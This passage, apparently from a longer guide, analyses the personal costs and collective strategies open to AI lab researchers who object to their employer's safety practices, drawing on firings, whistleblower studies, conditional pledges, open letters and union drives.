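OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for aligning superintelligence, in April 2024. He says HR had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He says OpenAI then fired him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers, and that he had removed anything sensitive first. He also says he turned down nearly $1 million in shares because accepting them required signing the exit agreement. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and disputed many of his other claims.

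A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

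Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but it didn't specify what the three had disclosed.

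Outsiders can't settle either dispute. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but a lab that wanted to remove a critic could use the same rule. All four researchers worked on safety, where sharing work with outside experts is often part of the job, and at least two of the cases concerned what someone had shared with such experts. The three dismissed in 2026 feared that the company's response had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could be true even if OpenAI was right to fire them, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is still safe to share. Dana could reduce the risk of sharing something by getting written approval that names the document and the recipient.

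### Dismissals after protests

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract. It fired 28 employees the day after the sit-ins and more the following week, about 50 in total by the organisers' count. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, and that protesters had stopped colleagues from working and made some feel threatened. The organisers said some of the 50 had only been standing nearby.

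A year later, Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted a speech at the company's fiftieth anniversary event to accuse Microsoft of supplying AI for Israel's war in Gaza. The company fired her. Vaniya Agrawal, who interrupted a later session, had already given notice, and Microsoft made her leave immediately. It dismissed another engineer in May for interrupting the chief executive, and four more employees in August after protests that included a sit-in at its president's office. In September, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president credited the newspaper. The protests may have sped up the company's response, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell.

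Both companies said they were punishing the disruption, not the opinion. If so, we can learn little from these cases about the risk of quietly declining an assignment, and cases where a manager gives the work to someone else don't make the news.

### What research on whistleblowers found

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17 percent of the cases. Among those whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Money made people more willing to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

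The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe surveyed and interviewed whistleblowers across the United States for *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999). In their sample, 69 percent lost their jobs or had to retire, 84 percent reported severe depression or anxiety, and 66 percent reported severe financial decline. Retaliation was harshest when the misconduct was a regular part of how the organisation made money, which is discouraging for a researcher who objects to a lab's main product.

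Later studies are small. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (Van der Velden et al., 2019) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with similar people from the general population. About 85 percent of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms such as anxiety, depression or sleeping problems, far more than in the comparison group. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) draws on interviews with 26 people who had helped the US government win fraud cases against drug companies. Their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, yet half reported health problems from the stress, and several said their finances were ruined before the money arrived.

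None of these is a random sample of people who report wrongdoing. A report that a manager quietly acts on leaves no lawsuit or news story, so researchers seldom find it. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and their employers punish 100 of them severely. If 60 percent of those 100 cases become public, but only 2 percent of the other 900 do, there will be 78 public cases. Sixty of them, or 77 percent, will involve severe punishment, although only 10 percent of all the employees who reported a problem were punished severely.

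Surveys of whole workforces avoid much of this problem. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010. Roughly a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they then faced reprisals or threats of reprisal. That rate is high but much lower than 82 percent, and it includes threats that nobody carried out. Government employees are also harder to fire than researchers at a lab.

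The public record can also understate retaliation. People who signed non-disparagement agreements can't describe what happened to them, and those who expected the worst retaliation may never have reported anything. Dana can reasonably conclude that retaliation is a serious risk, though probably less likely than the famous cases suggest.

### Gains after leaving, and costs to others

Several of the people in these disputes did well afterwards. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the website of its scenario *AI 2027* within a few weeks. He has almost certainly reached more people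 than he could have as an OpenAI employee.

These cases are also not representative, because all four people had rare skills and public reputations in an industry short of experts. A less prominent engineer who needs a reference may struggle to find another job. Some people who resign also give up less money than it seems. When Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares, Axios noted that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

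Colleagues also bear some of the consequences. Gebru's team lost both its leaders within three months, and about 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised, but did not say that the decision was wrong. Regardless of who was to blame, OpenAI lost people who worked on monitoring its models when it dismissed the three researchers.

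Employers can also lose a great deal, sometimes unfairly. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that a company's shares fell by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market in the five days around a public allegation. When the allegation is true, investors are only learning what the company should have told them. But shareholders and staff also lose money when somebody makes a false allegation by mistake, and the company may never fully recover its reputation.

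### What people say they would do

Researchers often say they would accept such costs. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 31 percent said they would "resign or threaten to resign" if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

The survey went to 3,030 researchers in 2019, and 524 completed at least part of it. The question about weapons went to a random 306 of them. Only the 225 who opposed such work then saw a list of possible actions, and 42 percent of these, about 95 people, chose resigning or threatening to resign. That is 31 percent of the 306. The survey counted threats and resignations together, though a threat is a much smaller sacrifice. About 80 percent of the respondents worked in universities, which are less likely than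 companies to order anyone to build a weapon.

The answers also depended on the application. Only 11 percent of those asked about surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 2 percent of those asked about military logistics, chose resigning or threatening to resign. In all three cases, more respondents chose to actively avoid the project, including 55 percent of those asked about weapons. Zhang and colleagues therefore found more support for refusing a task than for leaving a job, as one would expect from people who have thought about the consequences.

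*To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested how well people predict their own behaviour. An experimenter at a Dutch university asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting friends for a study of sensory deprivation, after mentioning that earlier participants had panicked. The students could comply, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box. About 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported it. When the researchers described the same situation to 138 other students, only 4 percent predicted they would comply, and 65 percent predicted they would report it.

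The students overestimated by a factor of seven how often they would report the study. If AI researchers overestimated themselves as badly, the 31 percent would shrink to under 5 percent. The ratio may differ, though, because the students had minutes to decide and no prior plan, whereas a researcher may have months to prepare.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found a related gap. Personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all better predictors of whether people said they would report wrongdoing than of whether they did. A lab employee's sincere statement about what they would do is therefore weak evidence, even to the employee. It becomes stronger if the person has saved money and talked to a lawyer.

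### Dana's costs, line by line

Suppose Dana works in California on an H-1B visa, earns $25,000 a month before tax and has $400,000 in unvested shares. That holding is not unusually large; an investor told Fortune (2026) that research scientists at a well-funded start-up can receive grants of $2 million to $4 million. The table compares two outcomes, using invented prices.

| Cost | New sponsor after two months | No sponsor in time, new job abroad after six months |
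|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Lost pay | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Health insurance for two months | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Employment and immigration lawyers | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Moving abroad | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $460,000 | $584,000 |

The shares are by far the biggest loss, but Dana has never had that money and doesn't need it to pay the rent. Dana does need enough cash to live on until the next job. If Dana spends $6,000 a month, that comes to $22,000 in the easier case and $70,000 in the harder one. Someone who saved $2,000 a month would have the smaller sum in 11 months and the larger one in just under three years. Dana shouldn't count on selling vested shares to pay these bills, because the shares may be locked up like Ho's.

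The visa sets the tightest deadline. A new employer normally has 60 days to file an H-1B petition, or less if the visa period runs out first, counted from the day Dana's job ends, not the day Dana gives notice. Dana can usually start the new job once the petition is filed. Under the rewritten line, Dana gives notice up to 30 days after getting the evidence. If Dana takes all 30 days and gives two weeks' notice, the job would end on day 44 and the 60 days would run out on day 104.

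But Dana also promised to object in writing within two days. If the lab reacted as Google did to Gebru and ended the job immediately, Dana would have to find a sponsor by day 62. Dana might reasonably not mention resigning in that first objection. Leaving the country before a new employer has filed could also make Dana harder to hire, because a September 2025 presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new petitions for workers abroad. An immigration lawyer could tell Dana whether such a fee still applies.

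### What preparation can reduce

Dana can do most of the preparation before any line is crossed. Apart from saving, the most useful steps are probably to talk to an immigration lawyer, keep copies of visa approvals and pay records at home, and stay in touch with two or three employers that sponsor visas. None of this requires taking the lab's documents. Preparing also makes the decision easier to carry out. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when US states raised unemployment benefits, more employees reported safety problems at work to the federal regulator.

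Dana can do little in advance to protect unvested shares. About $50,000 worth vest each quarter, so waiting a few weeks for the next vesting date could sometimes save that much, but there will always be another date after it. It is safer to budget as if all unvested shares were worth nothing. Dana also can't do much in advance about losing friends or sleeping badly, though a witness outside the lab may help with both.

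Several nonprofits give legal help. In the United States, Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project represent people who disclose wrongdoing, and The Signals Network can also arrange psychological care and temporary housing. Protect runs a free legal advice line in Britain. The AI Whistleblower Initiative specialises in AI companies, and its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. A researcher who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming could start there before deciding whether to report it.

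Most of this support is for people who disclose something. Someone who declines a task or resigns on principle will usually have to pay for their own advice, and there is much less financial help than legal help. When Kokotajlo wrote on a forum about the shares he expected to lose, one reader considered raising money to replace a substantial part of them, to set a precedent. Whoever ran a permanent fund would have to decide which resignations deserved support, and replacing Dana's shares alone would cost $400,000.

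## Acting together: letters, walkouts and conditional pledges

Resigning could cost Dana $460,000 and delay the lab's next model by as little as a day. If hundreds of researchers at every frontier lab stopped work at once, each would lose about as much as Dana, but together they might delay the whole industry by months. But whoever stops first may find that nobody follows.

### The coordination problem

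Robin and Noor, two invented researchers, train models at rival labs, and both think the labs are moving too fast. The table shows how good each outcome would be for each of them, with 0 for carrying on as they are.

| | Noor keeps working | Noor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Robin keeps working | Both get 0 | Robin gets 2, Noor gets −4 |
| Robin stops | Robin gets −4, Noor gets 2 | Both get 5 |

Both would most like to stop together, but whoever stops alone loses income and influence while the other lab takes the lead. If Robin thinks Noor will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 5p − 4(1 − p) to Robin and carrying on is worth 2p. Stopping is better only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Noor has to make the same calculation, so they may both carry on, despite wanting to stop, because neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

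A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only once a stated number of others have made it too. Suppose Robin and Noor can each sign a pledge to stop if the other also signs. If both sign, each gets 5 points. If only one signs, neither stops and each gets 0. Robin can therefore gain 5 points by signing and can't lose any, however unlikely Noor is to sign.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder version of the problem, in which each side does best by continuing while the other stops. Robin would face this if working while Noor stopped were worth 7 points instead of 2, perhaps because Robin's shares would rise sharply. Signing would still make sense, but once both had signed, each could gain 2 points by breaking the promise. A conditional pledge is therefore enough for people who only fear stopping in vain, but it needs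 some form of enforcement if they would also like to win the race.

Larger groups also have a free-rider problem. If a pledge needs 60 signatures and Robin expects 60 other people to sign, Robin can decline to sign, stay at work and still benefit from the pause.

### The proposal of May 2026

In May 2026 a writer on an online forum proposed a conditional pledge for frontier labs. It would work like this:

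1. A survey asks researchers under what conditions they would stop work, and what prevents them.
2. If enough of them seem willing, researchers sign a pledge to leave work on making models more capable for at least K months, once N people at each lab have signed.
3. A website shows how many people have signed at each lab, without naming the people or the labs. It might list 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B".
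4. When every lab reaches N, the signatories stop. They can take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

The writer left N and K open and was looking for someone else to run the project. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Part of the inspiration came from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. That was an easier case, since nobody was close to making or selling such an organism.

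The writer thought the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high tally would show that researchers were willing to give something up, whereas a letter shows only what they believe. A very low tally might also help by undermining the claim that the industry can regulate itself, though this is doubtful because officials could just as easily conclude that researchers aren't very worried.

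In an earlier forum discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless", but thought the job probably did more good than harm because it gave Anthropic more influence. If large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly, the employee "would probably quit for decision theory reasons". The idea is that when many people reason alike, each can treat their own choice as settling what all of them will do. The employee didn't believe that meaningful groups elsewhere reasoned this way. A conditional pledge would let someone in this position count how many people had promised to stop, instead of guessing how strangers think.

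### Difficulties with the pledge

Somebody has to check that signatories work where they say they do, or a few false signatures could trigger a walkout. Messages to work email addresses could confirm this, but employers can read them, and the writer knew of no method without risk. A law firm could inspect pay slips and publish only the number of signatories it verified. Encryption might also help. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses it to keep reports secret until several people have named the same attacker.

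Anonymity protects signatories from retaliation only until the pledge takes effect, because managers can then see who has stopped working, and names might leak earlier. US labour law may not protect a protest about danger to the public. Suppose the risk of retaliation makes signing 1 point worse for Robin, whether or not the pledge takes effect. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance of reaching the threshold is above one in five. A pledge that seems unlikely to reach its threshold will therefore attract few signatures and remain unlikely to reach it, so it may be better to publish the tallies only once they are high enough to encourage people.

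Many researchers at US labs are on visas like Dana's, which give them about 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If a lab fired them at the start of a three-month walkout, they could have to leave the country before the walkout ended. Their safest way to take part is probably to come to work and do only safety research, though a manager could fire them for that too.

Labs that don't join could overtake the ones that pause. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leaders. If so, a year's pause elsewhere would put those labs ahead. Requiring every lab to reach N before anyone pauses would prevent this, but it would also let the least willing lab block the pause. Researchers in China may risk trouble with the government as well as dismissal, so a pledge that depends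 on them may never take effect, while one that leaves them out may discourage people in the West from signing. A pause of a month or two would avoid most of this problem but gain much less time.

Finally, some signatories will back out when the threshold is reached. In the Dutch experiment on reporting an unethical study, students overestimated sevenfold how often they would report it, and anonymity makes backing out of a pledge easier. If a useful walkout needs 60 people at a lab and half of the signatories will back out, the threshold N has to be 120. Adding a second round would be safer than raising the threshold. Once N people have signed, each could have a week to confirm under their own name to the other signatories, and nobody would stop work unless 60 confirmed. Nobody would walk out alone, but the signatories would have to trust one another not to tell their managers.

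### What collective action has achieved

No group of lab employees has yet tried a pledge like this. They have signed many letters, with mixed results.

| Action | Signatories | Demand | What they risked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands | Drop the drone-footage contract and never build technology for war | Little by signing, but several people resigned | Google let the contract expire and published its AI principles |
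| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | The board must resign and reinstate Sam Altman | Little, because Microsoft had offered them jobs | Altman returned within days |
| Google and OpenAI, military use, early 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | Resist Pentagon pressure to loosen limits | Annoying their managers | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| Google, classified work, April 2026 | More than 600 | Refuse the classified contract | Annoying their managers | Google signed it |
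| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,300 | US support for an international effort to develop ways to slow AI | Very little, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No such effort by early December |

The Maven protest is the clearest success for people who objected on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) credits it with forcing Google to abandon the contract, and it kept Google out of weapons work for more than six years. But Google still finished the work it had agreed to do, and Palantir and other contractors carried on with Maven afterwards, so the Pentagon still got the software.

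The OpenAI letter was the most effective of the five. The board had fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Without them the company would have been worth very little, and the board gave way. But the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and they had a financial reason to make the threat, because the crisis had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The episode shows how much power a united staff has, but it is poor evidence that the same people would unite to give up money or to make their company slow down.

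The letters on military use achieved much less. Many of the people Google and OpenAI rely on signed them, declaring "We Will Not Be Divided" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI soon announced a Pentagon deal that it said kept the limits Anthropic had insisted on, so its staff may have got part of what they wanted, although critics found loopholes. Google's later contract had weaker wording. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Siding with staff had also become riskier for Google, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing its terms. None of the letters committed its signatories to stop work if their company ignored it.

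### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

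akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. The statement is hard to call a protest, since the named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Yet nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names even though their own employers supported the statement, which suggests that a riskier pledge would need very good protection for anonymity.

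The modest request attracted people with opposing views on whether to slow AI development. One OpenAI signatory wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while another wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes the disagreement. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". Far fewer than 1,324 people would therefore probably join a walkout.

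The letter may have helped most by showing researchers what their counterparts at other labs think. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in the US and China see that the others also want to slow down. Robin and Noor lack this information. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to "pace the frontier", in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They were also reacting to alarming behaviour by AI models, so the letter was at most one cause of their statement. President Trump rejected international control of AI that month, so the support the letter asked for looks unlikely.

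### A few stars or a large union

Alex Turner, who tried to stop Google's classified contract, thought that a few people who are very hard to replace have the leverage. He therefore tried to persuade Jeff Dean to confront Google's chief executive. By Turner's account, several senior employees signalled that they would do the same if Dean did, which amounted to a small conditional pledge triggered by one person. The plan failed, but as far as anyone outside knows, Dean never threatened to leave over the contract, so Turner's theory about leverage went largely untested.

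The evidence for Turner's view is better at OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that a small group of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, have become nearly as influential as chief executives in debates about AI safety. OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI replied that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy, and sources told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. The researchers probably had real influence, but over donations and lobbying, which are much easier to change than a training schedule.

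Others think researchers gain leverage by acting in large numbers, and that a union can organise them. In May 2026, staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions. According to the Communication Workers Union, 98 percent of its members there backed the bid, though DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The members wanted Google to restore its old exclusion of weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini.

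Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 staff, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

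Winning the vote might not give them the right to refuse work. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. British law mostly supports this, because a union recognised through the committee can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays but needs the employer's agreement to go further. But the campaign may already have had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union, resigned over military work and published a contract that banned staff for life from disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend such contracts. Liguori didn't have Dean's standing, so this small success owes more to publicity and organisation than to her being irreplaceable.

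A company could try to split a large group by offering a few of its senior members huge retention bonuses. Whether this works depends on how many signatures the group can spare. If a pledge needs 60 people and has 75, managers must persuade 16 of them to withdraw to stop it, and they can't make offers to people whose names they don't know. A group of five prominent researchers who will act only together fails if one of them accepts. Turner's plan avoided this problem by depending on a single person, but that person's reluctance was enough to end it.

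Unvested shares discourage large groups from acting together more than bonuses do, because they affect nearly everybody. They also partly explain why unions are rare in technology. Steinhorn cites official US figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are union members, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. A temporary pause is much cheaper than resigning if the lab takes people back. About $50,000 of Dana's shares vest each quarter. Someone with the same shares who took three months' unpaid leave might have to wait longer for $50,000, but would forfeit all $400,000 by resigning. A union contract could also keep shares vesting during a strike and protect people on visas. In the United States, however, team leaders often can't join a union, and employers may permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions.

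### Leverage as AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that labs need their researchers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. How much a walkout would slow such a lab depends on whether the agents can carry on without the people who left.

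Suppose a lab's 100 researchers do 100 person-days of work each day and its agents do another 300. If 30 researchers walk out and the agents carry on without them, the lab loses 30 of its 400 person-days, or 7.5 percent. If the agents those 30 people supervised can't do anything useful without them, the lab also loses 90 person-days of agent work. The total loss is then 30 percent, the same as if the lab had no agents. A real lab is probably somewhere between these two cases.

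Each improvement in what agents can do alone makes a walkout less disruptive to the lab. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. The same applies to a conditional pledge. Researchers who wait until AI can do most of their work will have better evidence about the danger, but by then their stopping work may barely slow the lab.

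### Who would be left in charge

Another objection to walkouts is that they remove the people most worried about safety and leave the least careful in charge, both within teams and across whole labs. In his thezvi blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough calculation that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. He adds that xAI was conspicuously missing. If only the signatories had walked out, Anthropic would have lost about five times as large a share of its staff as Google would have lost of its AI staff, and xAI would have lost almost nobody. That would be worrying if Anthropic is the most careful of these companies.

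The May proposal would prevent the most lopsided walkouts, because nobody stops work until every lab has reached N. But the same N is a larger share of the staff at a smaller lab. By the staff numbers used in that calculation, 100 people are 1.8 percent of Anthropic's staff and 1 percent of OpenAI's. A threshold set as a percentage of each lab's research staff would be fairer.

A mass resignation would remove the people who test and monitor models, possibly while agents kept the research going. Under the May proposal, people would stop only the work that makes models more capable, so Dana and the rest of the testing team would keep working. That answers much of the objection, unless managers fire everyone who takes part, which would turn the pause into a mass resignation. A pledge should specify in advance what the remaining signatories will do if that happens.
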